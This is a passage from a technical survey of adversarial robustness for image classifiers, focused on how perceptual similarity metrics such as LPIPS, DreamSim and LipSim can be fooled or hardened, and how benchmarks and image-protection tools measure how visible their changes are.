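PAT came second of the sixteen in the worst case, but with a score of only 3.04. Its accuracy on at least one of the 180 attacks was about 3% of a specialist's. The highest worst-case score was 3.30, and Dai and colleagues point out that every defence did worse than random guessing on its worst attack. Averaged over all attacks, PAT came sixth, behind networks trained on Lp noise that scored up to 67.76. It had the best score against stAdv, 50.35, which fits the pattern in Laidlaw and colleagues' results. Its accuracy on unaltered images, 71.58%, was among the lowest.

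The worst-case scores are low partly because of the attack strengths on the list. The L∞ attacks go up to about 25/255, the size at which Sharif and colleagues misled human labellers, so some of the images counted as errors may no longer clearly show their original class. Dividing by a specialist's accuracy doesn't correct for this, because the specialist has also learned to keep the original label. Excessive L∞ budgets don't fully explain the low scores, though, because attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist overall. Against elastic warps of at most one pixel, the best of the sixteen networks had an average score of 38.48.

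The network with the highest worst-case score was trained with a direct successor to PAT. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal describe the method in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022). They prove a bound on how much worse a network can do on an unforeseen attack than on the one it trained on. The bound depends on how far the features of two altered versions of the same image can differ, so they add a penalty for such differences to the training loss. Adding the penalty to PAT raised the benchmark's worst-case score from 3.04 to 3.30 and accuracy on unaltered images from 71.58% to 72.47%.

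More training data improved PAT's average score more than its worst-case score. Dai and colleagues used PAT to train a smaller network on a million additional synthetic images. Its average score was 69.14, slightly above the best on their leaderboard, but the worst-case score hardly changed. They used weaker Lp attacks here, so the 69.14 isn't strictly comparable with the leaderboard average. Longer training also raised the average but lowered the worst-case score, because the network became less robust to elastic warps.

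These accuracies are upper limits, since a better search might find errors that the tested attacks missed. For Lp noise, both PAT's original evaluation and *MultiRobustBench* used attacks from the AutoAttack collection that are hard to improve on. For stAdv and ReColorAdv, the original evaluation ran 200 steps of the standard attack and the benchmark ran only 20. Robustness to Wasserstein changes looked good until researchers improved the search, so PAT's scores against warps and recolouring, where its advantage is largest, most need a stronger test.

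## How perceptual metrics themselves can be fooled, and attempts to harden them

LPIPS compares a network's activations on two images, so the small pixel changes that fool classifiers can also give an image a large LPIPS distance from its original. The opposite error occurs when people easily see a change but the network responds weakly to it, so the distance barely changes.

LPIPS can assign a small distance to a visible change or a large distance to an invisible one, and which error does harm depends on how the metric is used. When researchers use LPIPS to keep an attack invisible, the first error is the harmful one, because the limit on distance still allows some visible changes. Both errors harm a defender who trains within an LPIPS budget, as in self-bounded perceptual training. In an evaluation, the harmful error depends on whether a low or a high score counts as success. If a low LPIPS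 is offered as proof that a change is invisible, the change may still be visible. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (2026) instead treats a higher LPIPS as a sign that a defence disrupted a fake more effectively, so a disruption that nobody can see could be counted as effective.

### Pushing the distance the wrong way

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, produced both errors on purpose. To get a visible change with a small distance, they took a photograph $a$ and a quite different photograph $b$, and searched for the image nearest to $b$ that LPIPS still placed close to $a$:

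$$\min_x \|x - b\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(a, x) \leq \varepsilon$$

One study searched for images that LPIPS wrongly rates as close to a photograph $a$. It limited their LPIPS distance from $a$ to ε, the distance between $a$ and a slightly noisy copy of it. Across 30 photographs, the images it found were on average about 16 times as far from $a$ in L2 as the noisy copy was, and some looked wildly different from $a$. The study also tested for the opposite error by keeping the L2 distance small and making the LPIPS distance as large as possible. The resulting images looked almost the same as the originals, but when LPIPS used the VGG network, their distance from the originals was 3.1 times the average distance between different photographs in the set. No viewers took part, so the judgment that these images looked almost the same rests on the small L2 distance and the printed examples.

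Both attacks work because LPIPS is far more sensitive to some changes than to others. For a small change $v$, the distance is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2} v^\top H v$, where the matrix $H$ describes the sensitivity in each direction. Kettunen and colleagues estimated the largest and smallest sensitivities around ten photographs and found a ratio of about 112 million. Distance grows with the square of the length of $v$, so one change can be about 10,000 times as long as another with the same LPIPS distance. PPGD, the perceptual attack of Laidlaw and colleagues, tends to change images in the directions where LPIPS is insensitive.

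### Reversing a ranking on which people agree

A 10% rise in one metric doesn't mean the same as a 10% rise in another, so it's hard to tell from score changes which metric is easier to fool. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) compared rankings instead. They used BAPPS, a dataset Zhang and colleagues had collected for LPIPS, in which each triplet contains a reference patch and two distorted versions of it. They kept the 12,227 triplets, out of 36,344, on which all five people had chosen the same version as closer to the reference. Then they altered the closer version until the metric ranked it as the farther one.

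| Metric | Agreed with people before the attack | Reversed by projected gradient descent | Reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3% | almost 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

The last two columns count only triplets on which the metric had agreed with people. WaDIQaM-FR and DISTS are learned metrics like LPIPS, but DISTS compares features over the whole image instead of position by position. Projected gradient descent could change each value by at most about 4 steps out of 255, and the changes that fooled LPIPS with AlexNet had a root-mean-square size of 1.3 steps. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that such changes were invisible, which seems right for most of them, since Sen and colleagues' participants needed about 2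 steps to notice similar noise on the macaw.

The failure rates need careful interpretation, because even L2, which has no network to fool, failed on 24% of triplets. An L2 distance can never change by more than the L2 length of the alteration, so the two L2 distances being compared in those triplets must have been close before the attack. The clearest comparison comes from another dataset, PieAPP, restricted to triplets on which more than 85% of people agreed. With images of 256 by 256 pixels, the attack reversed the rankings of L2 on 6% of triplets, DISTS on 4% and LPIPS with AlexNet on 73%. On a third dataset, the attack reversed nearly every L2 ranking at that size, so the equally high LPIPS rate there is little evidence of a weakness specific to LPIPS.

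In the reverse attack, Ghildyal and Liu altered the patch that people had judged less similar to the reference. Changes of about the same size made LPIPS rank it as the closer patch on 60% of triplets.

An attacker without access to a metric can still try changes made to fool a different one. Ghildyal and Liu fooled LPIPS (AlexNet) with stAdv warps, discarded every warp they could see, and tested the remaining 2,726 altered patches on other metrics. They then added 20 steps of pixel noise, also computed to fool LPIPS.

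| Metric | Reversed by warps | Reversed by warps and noise |
|---|---|---|
| WaDIQaM-FR | 3% | 11% |
| L2 | 4% | 12% |
| SSIM | 4% | 26% |
| DISTS | 6% | 33% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 6% | 43% |
| E-LPIPS | 21% | 33% |
| PIM | 31% | 39% |

WaDIQaM-FR was the easiest metric to fool directly but the hardest to fool with perturbations made to fool another metric, so a low rate in this table does not show that a metric is robust. On the PieAPP dataset, these transferred perturbations reversed at most 11% of any metric's rankings. Transfer seems to be a threat mainly when the two images being ranked are already about equally similar to the reference.

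### Shifts of a pixel or two

A metric can also fail without an attacker. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022), Ghildyal and Liu shifted the images in BAPPS sideways by one to three pixels relative to their references and counted how often the ranking flipped. For LPIPS with AlexNet, a one-pixel shift flipped about 7% of the rankings and a three-pixel shift flipped about 10%. Changes to the network, including filters that smooth the activations before the network downsamples them, cut the one-pixel rate to 3.5% and left agreement with human judgments at 69.8%.

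That is still much better than the older formulas. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020), which introduced PIM, shifted the reference patches in the experiment where people say whether two patches are the same. A two-pixel shift lowered scores by about 18 points for a multi-scale version of SSIM, 7 for LPIPS without learned weights, 3 for LPIPS with them, and less than 1 for PIM. But PIM did worst of the metrics in the table above when the warps were adversarial. Similarly, borrowed warps reversed only 4% of the shift-tolerant LPIPS's rankings, while direct pixel noise reversed 48% on the larger PieAPP images.

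Larger movements remain a problem for LPIPS. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) reports that rotating one image by 30 degrees raises LPIPS distances, and that ordinary blur and noise lower the scores of DreamSim, a newer metric. The paper promotes a rival measure for detecting copied images.

### Averaging over random transformations

E-LPIPS, the repair that Kettunen and colleagues proposed, computes LPIPS many times on randomly transformed copies and takes the average:

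$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x, x') = \mathbb{E}_T\left[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x), T(x'))\right]$$

Each $T$ shifts the image by up to 7 pixels, flips it, reorders its colour channels, changes its brightness and shrinks it. The network also switches off 1% of its activations at random. An attacker must find one change that works under nearly all of these conditions.

In the attack that searched for visible changes at a small perceptual distance, hardening the metric reduced the average L2 distance from 16 times that of the noisy copy to 3 times. Adding layers and smoother pooling lowered the figure to 14.5, then shifts and flips lowered it to 10.8, colour changes to 6.3, changes of size to 4.6, and dropout to 3.0. In the opposite attack, which searched for invisible changes at a large perceptual distance, that distance fell from 3.1 times the average between different photographs to 0.6 times. Agreement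 with human judgements hardly changed, at 69.2% compared with 68.7% and 70.1% for two ordinary versions of LPIPS.

Random transformations had failed as a defence for classifiers because an attacker can average over them. Kettunen and colleagues let their attacker do the same. They suggest that the metric resists attack better because an attacker has to control activations throughout the network, whereas fooling a classifier only requires changing its final output. They call this explanation preliminary and claim no guarantee.

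E-LPIPS did less well in the later tests. Borrowed warps reversed 21% of its rankings, compared with 6% for ordinary LPIPS with VGG, although some of this difference may be sampling noise because E-LPIPS uses random draws to estimate distance. One-pixel shifts reversed 8.7% of its rankings, slightly more than for LPIPS with AlexNet. The random shifts in $T$ can't help there, because they move both images together and leave the misalignment unchanged.

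### Training the metric on altered images

*R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) applies adversarial training to the metric itself, again using the BAPPS triplets. At each step, an attack alters one of the two distorted patches within an L∞ or L2 budget to make the metric's output differ from human judgments. Training then adjusts the weights $w_l$ to restore the agreement, while the AlexNet that produces the activations stays fixed.

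Training on L∞ changes lowered agreement with people only from 69.8% to 69.2%, averaged over the six kinds of distortion in BAPPS. Under an attack of 8/255 on one patch, it raised agreement from 59.9% to 62.4%. That gain is small, and even 59.9% looks too high. Ghildyal and Liu reversed most LPIPS rankings with half that budget, so the attack used to test R-LPIPS was probably weak. A stronger attack by Croce and colleagues, described below, left R-LPIPS with 7% on BAPPS at 4/255, though their table gives exactly the same attacked scores for one version of another metric, so a copying error is possible. Reweighting the activations gives limited protection when an attack can still change the activations themselves substantially.

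Ghazanfari and colleagues also used R-LPIPS to limit the size of attacks on networks trained with perceptual adversarial training. Replacing LPIPS with R-LPIPS in the Lagrangian attack, while keeping the limit at 0.5, cut the AlexNet-bounded network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 9.8% to 0.2%. They concluded that the new attacks are stronger, but R-LPIPS gives pixel changes much smaller distances than LPIPS does, so the same limit allows larger changes. The researchers describe these changes as invisible but did not test them on viewers.

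### Limiting how fast the distance can change

By 2023, DreamSim was the metric that agreed best with people. It joins the outputs of three large vision networks into a list of numbers for each image, called an embedding, and compares two images by the angle between their embeddings. Its developers tuned it on NIGHTS, a set of triplets of generated images that differ in features such as pose, colour and the number of objects.

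In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked the reference images in NIGHTS. DreamSim matched people's choices on 96.2% of triplets before the attack, on 46.3% with an L2 budget of 0.5, and on 0.9% with a budget of 2. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, those budgets correspond to average changes of about 0.3 and 1.3 steps out of 255. In a separate test, changes with an L2 length of 1 moved ImageNet photographs an average DreamSim distance of about 0.6 from their originals, roughly as far apart as pictures of quite different things.

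Their alternative, LipSim, uses a network $f$ whose layers are built so that its output never moves farther than its input. Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz. If every embedding also has length 1, and the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle, then

$$|d(x+\delta, y) - d(x, y)| = |\langle f(x+\delta) - f(x),\, f(y)\rangle| \leq \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \leq \|\delta\|_2$$

An alteration with an L2 length of 0.1 can therefore change the distance by at most 0.1, whatever the attacker does. For a reference $x$ and two candidates $x_0$ and $x_1$, no alteration of $x$ shorter than

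$$R = \frac{|d(x, x_0) - d(x, x_1)|}{\|f(x_0) - f(x_1)\|_2}$$

can reverse the ranking. If the distances are 0.30 and 0.25 and the candidates' embeddings are 0.25 apart, $R$ is 0.2.

Ghazanfari and colleagues trained LipSim to copy DreamSim's embeddings on ImageNet, then tuned it on NIGHTS. The version with the largest safety margin matched human judgments on 82.9% of triplets, 13 points less than DreamSim. It was certified to stay correct on 66.4% of triplets for changes up to 36/255 in L2 length, and on 23.5% for changes up to 108/255. These radii are tiny, since a length of 36/255 is only enough to move 1,296 of the photograph's 150,528 values by one step each, or a single value by 36 steps. LipSim did better under actual attacks than its certificates guarantee. A version with a smaller margin still matched human judgments on 72.2% of triplets at an L2 budget of 2, where DreamSim matched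 almost none.

### Metrics from robust vision networks

All the repairs so far left agreement with people the same or made it worse. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, found a case where it improved. CLIP is a network that learned to match pictures with their captions, and the angle between two of its image embeddings already serves as a fair measure of similarity. They retrained its image encoder on ImageNet pictures altered by up to 4/255. One of their two methods, FARE, needs no labels and minimises

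$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x + \delta)\|_2^2$$

where $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one. The embedding of an altered picture thus has to stay near the one that the original encoder gave the clean picture.

Croce and colleagues then ran the same attacks on the reference images for all the metrics:

| Metric | NIGHTS, no attack | L∞, 4/255 | L2 = 3 |
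|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim, largest margin | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CLIP retrained with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% |
| The same, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% |

Retraining raised agreement with people by 3 to 7 points across several encoders, without using human similarity judgements. The researchers suspect that retraining suppresses features that people don't use. That would fit the results of Gaziv and colleagues, whose changes hardly affected people unless a robust network had computed them. Neither longer attacks nor an attack that needs no gradients lowered the scores much, so a weak search is less likely to explain them.

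The tuned encoder did much worse on BAPPS, where it matched human judgments on 74.9% of triplets without an attack but only 30.2% under the L∞ attack. BAPPS covers blur, noise and similar damage to small patches, which is closer to what an imperceptibility budget has to measure than the poses and object counts in NIGHTS. The robust encoders are therefore well suited to finding pictures with similar content, but their NIGHTS scores don't show whether they can detect when a change becomes visible. In one test of content matching, a filter detected pornography by comparing each new picture with 1,500 labelled ones. Changes of up to 8/255 cut its detection rate from 95.6% to 5.4% with DreamSim, and from 92.2% to 75.0% with the FARE encoder.

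### An Lp budget inside the metric

R-LPIPS, LipSim and the robust CLIP encoders all use an Lp budget to decide which changes the metric should ignore, so they still depend on the norms that learned metrics were supposed to replace. E-LPIPS includes an L2 distance between pixel values as one of its layers.

This need not be circular. To harden a metric, every change within the budget must be invisible, but the budget need not include every invisible change, so a tiny budget can be enough. The typical participant in Sen and colleagues' experiment would probably have missed changes of one step in 255, and a metric whose output changes sharply in response to them is wrong. LipSim's certificates use budgets small enough to meet this requirement. The budget of 4/255 for the CLIP encoders comes close, since Laidlaw and colleagues' viewers called such noise "different" 11% of the time, compared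 with 4% for identical pictures.

The circularity becomes a problem at larger budgets, where changes assumed to be nearly invisible may not be. To show that LPIPS is fragile, Ghazanfari and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs by up to 0.05 in L∞, about 13 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. Nearly all the results had an LPIPS distance above 0.5, which they counted as an error because they took the changes to be nearly invisible. But in Laidlaw and colleagues' study, participants already answered "different" 39% of the time at 8 steps. Some of the large LPIPS distances were therefore probably correct, and a metric that gives small distances for such changes, as R-LPIPS did, may fail to register differences that people can see.

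Even when the Lp budget allows only imperceptible changes, robustness training addresses just one of a metric's two errors, assigning large distances to images that look the same. It does not address the other, assigning small distances to images that look different. A network that gives every image the same embedding is 1-Lipschitz and perfectly robust, yet it puts all images at distance zero. Only the human judgements used in training keep a metric away from that extreme, and they cover ordinary distortions, not changes optimised to be visible while keeping the metric distance small. Slight warps and one-pixel shifts also fall outside any tiny Lp budget, so this training gives no assurance about them.

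### Why a classifier is hard to certify over an LPIPS budget

LipSim's certificate covers the metric, but a defender would want a proof that a classifier gives the same output for every image within some LPIPS distance of the original. A second network determines which images fall within that distance, so they don't form a simple box as they would under an L∞ budget. A verifier would have to analyze both networks at once, and exact verification is already NP-complete for one.

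Certifying an L2 ball large enough to contain every change within the LPIPS budget doesn't work either. Its radius would have to be at least the length of the longest permitted change, which Kettunen and colleagues estimate can be thousands of times the length of the shortest change that uses up the budget. For E-LPIPS, the same calculation gives a smaller but still large factor of about 160.

Some proofs based on random sampling also need the triangle inequality, which requires that the direct distance between two images is never longer than a detour through a third. LPIPS in its usual form adds up squared differences and can violate this. If three images have activations 0, 1 and 2, the detour from the first to the third through the second has length 1 + 1 = 2, but the direct distance is 4. Taking the square root, as Laidlaw and colleagues do, fixes this violation. Ghazanfari and colleagues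 note that an earlier method for certifying the outputs of perceptual metrics had to use an approximate version of the inequality, which made its bounds very loose.

One easy way to get a certificate is to give the classifier only the activations φ that define the distance. A standard L2 certificate in activation space then covers every image within the LPIPS budget. But the classifier also misses every change that the metric misses, as in self-bounded perceptual training.

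## Which measures tools, contests and benchmarks use

Some people alter their own pictures before publishing them, so that AI systems can't learn their face or their artistic style. The tools they use work much like adversarial attacks, but a tool that leaves ugly marks will lose its users. Several tools therefore limit their changes with a perceptual measure instead of an Lp distance. Fawkes, which alters photographs so that face-recognition systems learn a false likeness, uses structural dissimilarity, which turns SSIM into a distance:

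$$\mathrm{DSSIM}(x, x') = \frac{1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(x, x')}{2}$$

Glaze, which protects artists against imitation of their style, and Nightshade, which makes pictures harmful as training data for image generators, use LPIPS.

Artists can compare the protected picture with the original, so they may object to any visible difference. Their audience sees only the published version and will object only if something in it looks wrong. DSSIM and LPIPS measure the difference from the original, which is closer to how artists judge the picture than to how their audience does.

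Both measures also average over the whole picture, so they can understate noise in flat areas of artwork such as plain backgrounds, where people notice it most easily. If a tool adds noise that halves the SSIM of a plain background filling a tenth of a painting, the whole painting still has an SSIM of about 0.95, which is a DSSIM of only 0.025.

### Eight protections at the same pixel budget

Ye, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, compared eight other methods of protecting pictures against DreamBooth, a technique that adapts an image generator to a particular person or style from a few examples. The methods alter the examples so that the adapted generator produces poor imitations. The researchers gave every method the same L∞ budgets and measured the distortion. The table shows results for five of the methods on 512 by 512 pixel photographs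 of faces.

| Method | LPIPS at 4/255 | SSIM at 4/255 | LPIPS at 16/255 | SSIM at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCloak | 0.064 | 0.968 | 0.444 | 0.640 |
| Mist | 0.067 | 0.955 | 0.430 | 0.603 |
| SimAC | 0.089 | 0.943 | 0.389 | 0.650 |
| FSGM | 0.120 | 0.934 | 0.412 | 0.692 |
| ASPL | 0.121 | 0.932 | 0.463 | 0.605 |

At the small budget, MetaCloak had the least distortion of all eight methods by every measure. At the large budget, SimAC had the lowest LPIPS and FSGM the highest SSIM, while MetaCloak dropped to sixth on LPIPS and third on SSIM. FSGM had been second to last on both measures at 4/255, so a method's rank at one budget says little about its rank at another. (Ye and colleagues write that SimAC consistently has the lowest LPIPS, but at 4/255 their own figures put it sixth.)

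The study also reports a total CIEDE2000 colour difference for each method. If this total is an L2 norm over all pixels, as in the PerC-C&W attack, it amounts to between 1.7 and 2.5 per pixel at 4/255 and between 6.7 and 8.6 at 16/255. By the rough guide for CIEDE2000, a viewer would need to look closely to see the changes at 4/255 from five of the eight methods, but would see all the changes at 16/255 at a glance. The study did not test this on viewers.

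Low distortion is only useful if the protection still works. Ye and colleagues found that generators trained on FSGM's pictures still produced fairly high-quality images, which suggests that FSGM disrupted the generators less. Comparing distortion alone therefore tends to favour weak methods.

### Contests with human judges

A contest can use human judges instead of a distance limit. The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest, which Tom Brown and colleagues proposed in 2018, let attackers submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, as long as human judges agreed on which of the two it showed. This rule requires the picture to have a clear label but doesn't limit how strange it looks. A 2021 competition on attacking ImageNet classifiers also dropped the distance limit and took the quality of the altered pictures into account.

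Human judges are practical for a contest but not for adversarial training, which on CIFAR-10 produces five million altered pictures in 100 passes through the data.

### Pixel budgets with perceptual scores alongside

RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard for defended image classifiers, ranks networks by their accuracy under attacks with fixed Lp budgets, a rule that anyone can apply in the same way. Most research on attacks still uses such budgets. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) note that attacks on pixels often rely on Lp norms to keep changes imperceptible. They list SSIM, LPIPS, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) as ways to measure imperceptibility after an attack.

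PSNR adds nothing to an L2 distance. For pixel values from 0 to 1 and images with $d$ values,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

so ranking images of the same size by PSNR ranks them by L2 distance, only in reverse. A paper that reports a high PSNR as evidence of imperceptibility is still relying on an Lp norm.

Perceptual scores can help in choosing among changes that the same Lp budget allows. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, started from an L1 budget, which limits the total size of all changes, and added a cap on the change to each value. Without the cap, an attacker could use their ImageNet budget of 20 to change 20 values by the full range from 0 to 1. With a cap of 4/255, an attacker who uses the whole budget must change at least 1,275 values.

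The cap hardly weakened most attacks on ordinary networks. One attack on a ResNet-50 succeeded 89.0% of the time without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. In some of the ImageNet tests, the images changed under the cap had lower LPIPS and DISTS distances from the originals. Shirian and colleagues treat those distances only as supporting measurements and state that a lower distance does not establish that people can't see a change.

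The continued use of Lp budgets shows that they are convenient and make results comparable, but not that they match human vision. The use of LPIPS as a supporting score is also weak evidence that it matches human vision, because the pictures it scores come from attacks that limit pixel changes and don't try to keep LPIPS low. If LPIPS set the limit instead, the attack would search for visible changes that LPIPS scores as small, and Kettunen and colleagues showed that such changes exist. Protective tools come closer to a real test because their users look at the results, though users may accept visible marks in exchange for protection.

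### RAID and the word "imperceptible"

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) use pixel budgets in *RAID*, a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images. They made its 216,000 altered images from both real and generated ones by attacking seven detectors at once, with L∞ budgets of 8, 16 and 32 steps out of 255.

The last column below shows the average relative drop in AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random generated image higher than a random real one. These figures come from a smaller test on 1,000 images, which ran each detector on images with changes computed on the other six detectors.

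| L∞ budget | LPIPS | SSIM | Drop in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 64.8% |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 78.7% |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 86.8% |

Random noise within the same budgets lowered AUROC by at most 15.9%, so the damage comes mainly from the direction of the changes. The smallest budget, 8 steps, achieved most of the effect. Raising it to 32 steps added 22 points to the drop but more than quadrupled LPIPS. A forger worried about being noticed would probably stay near 8 steps, but Eddoubi and colleagues recommend testing detectors at 16 and 32 steps as a worst case.

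They decline to call any of these changes imperceptible. They write that the smallest budget has the lowest measured distortion, but that neither LPIPS nor SSIM shows whether a change is too small for people to see. They describe the larger changes as clearly measurable, and as bounded rather than invisible.

Detecting computer-generated pictures also changes which sense of "the same" matters. Enough noise can turn a picture of a horse into one that people call a dog, but a computer-generated picture is still computer-generated however much noise is added. A forger needs people who see only the altered picture not to become suspicious. In the SCOOTER study, distances from the original were poor predictors of whether they did.

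### An attack compared with a two-pixel crop

Few readers know what an LPIPS of 0.09 looks like. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) provide a comparison by measuring ordinary edits as well as their attack. The attack targeted models that answer questions about pictures and had an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Change | LPIPS | SSIM |
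|---|---|---|
| High-quality JPEG compression | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack changes a picture about as much as a trivial crop does when measured by LPIPS, but the crop lowers SSIM far more. This reflects SSIM's known difficulty with shifts, since cropping and resizing moves many edges by a fraction of a pixel or more. On average, the attack would meet a minimum SSIM of 0.85 and the crop would not.

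The LPIPS comparison may also make the attack seem less noticeable, relative to the crop, than it is. LPIPS reacts to small shifts too, though less strongly, so its score may overstate how different the crop looks to a viewer. Someone who sees only the altered picture cannot tell that two pixels have been cropped, but might notice the attack's faint grain on a smooth surface. Viewers in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment often noticed noise of that size, though they had just seen the original.

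Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the change small but do not claim it is invisible, because close inspection reveals it in a minority of the pictures. LPIPS varied widely between pictures, with a mean of 0.067 and a maximum of 0.385, which is close to the average for RAID at four times the budget. Viewers are most likely to notice the change in pictures with high scores, so the highest scores are worth reporting along with the mean.

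### Nine indices for one attack

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report nine quality indices in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* because they consider no single one sufficient. They study transfer attacks, which an attacker computes on one network to try to fool others. Many of these attacks change a large share of the pixel values by the full amount the L∞ budget allows, which leaves coloured speckles and rings around edges. The researchers add a penalty on the largest change in the picture. The largest change usually stays at the limit, but they suggest that fewer pixel values change by that much. For one common attack, with the budget held at 16/255, the penalty lowered LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198, and the attack succeeded slightly more often.

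With these results, one can compare the LPIPS scores that different studies report for the same L∞ budget.

| L∞ budget | Study | Pictures | Average LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Ye and colleagues | Faces | 0.064 to 0.121 |
| 8/255 | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Photographs | 0.067 |
| 8/255 | Eddoubi and colleagues | Real and generated | 0.09 |
| 16/255 | Dai and colleagues | Photographs | 0.128 to 0.343 |
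| 16/255 | Eddoubi and colleagues | Real and generated | 0.24 |
| 16/255 | Ye and colleagues | Faces | 0.389 to 0.463 |
| 32/255 | Eddoubi and colleagues | Real and generated | 0.40 |

At an L∞ budget of 16/255, the average LPIPS scores differ by a factor of more than three. Some of this difference comes from the attacks, since those that Dai and colleagues tested differ by a factor of 2.7 on the same photographs. The rest may come from the content of the pictures (faces have smooth skin and often blurred backgrounds), their size, or differences between versions of LPIPS. LPIPS scores are therefore hard to compare across papers, and an L∞ budget is only a rough guide to how distorted the pictures will be.

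The nine indices often differ on which of two attacks is cleaner. Dai and colleagues tested MDCSMI and OPS, among other transfer attacks, at 16/255 before adding their penalty.

| Index | What it measures | MDCSMI | OPS | Cleaner attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | L2 distance, reversed | 25.57 | 26.18 | OPS |
| MS-SSIM | SSIM at several scales | 0.903 | 0.879 | MDCSMI |
| LPIPS | Network activations, position by position | 0.343 | 0.293 | OPS |
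| DISTS | Network activations, over the whole image | 0.240 | 0.276 | MDCSMI |
| TOPIQ | Learned quality score, with the original | 0.547 | 0.440 | MDCSMI |
| LF | Change in the coarse part of the image | 0.0266 | 0.0337 | MDCSMI |
| NIQE | Departure from typical natural pictures | 23.74 | 6.75 | OPS |
| CLIP-IQA | Quality as judged by CLIP, without the original | 0.488 | 0.526 | OPS |
| FID | Difference between whole collections | 73.25 | 143.21 | MDCSMI |

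Five indices favour MDCSMI and four favour OPS. This majority doesn't establish that MDCSMI is better, because the indices are not independent and nobody knows how much weight each deserves. But reporting all nine makes it harder for researchers to pick the one that suits their method.

Another problem with FID is that a high score may partly reflect an attack's success rather than how unnatural people would find its pictures. Among the seven transfer attacks without the penalty, FID rises in the same order as the success rate, from 41 for ordinary projected gradient descent, which succeeded 32% of the time, to 143 for OPS, which succeeded 96% of the time. FID compares activations inside an Inception network, and changes that fool many networks probably disturb those activations as well.

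### Comparing attacks that succeed equally often

An earlier benchmark of 23 transfer attacks found that nearly all of them looked worse than projected gradient descent at a budget of 16/255. Dai and colleagues object that projected gradient descent looks cleaner mainly because the comparison uses a budget at which it rarely succeeds. They ran each attack at budgets from 2 to 32 steps and compared the images at equal success rates. Stronger attacks reached a 32% success rate with a much smaller budget, and at that rate their images were less distorted than those from projected gradient descent.

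This is a fairer comparison for an attacker, who can choose the budget, but the distortion at a fixed budget still matters to a defender who tests networks that way.

Comparing attacks at equal success rates also changed the results for those designed to be hard to see. The next comparison used attacks computed on a vision transformer, with a success rate of about 63%. PS Attack, which uses a model of just-noticeable differences to decide where to change a picture, had an LPIPS of 0.320. CAME, which directs its changes to regions that matter to several classifiers, had 0.156, and OPS with the new penalty had 0.042. PS Attack had the worst LPIPS even though it was the one built on a model of what people notice. Its model of visibility may be poor, it may have needed a much larger budget to succeed that often, or LPIPS may be inaccurate for these pictures. Dai and colleagues did not show the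 pictures to viewers, and they name human studies as the natural next step.
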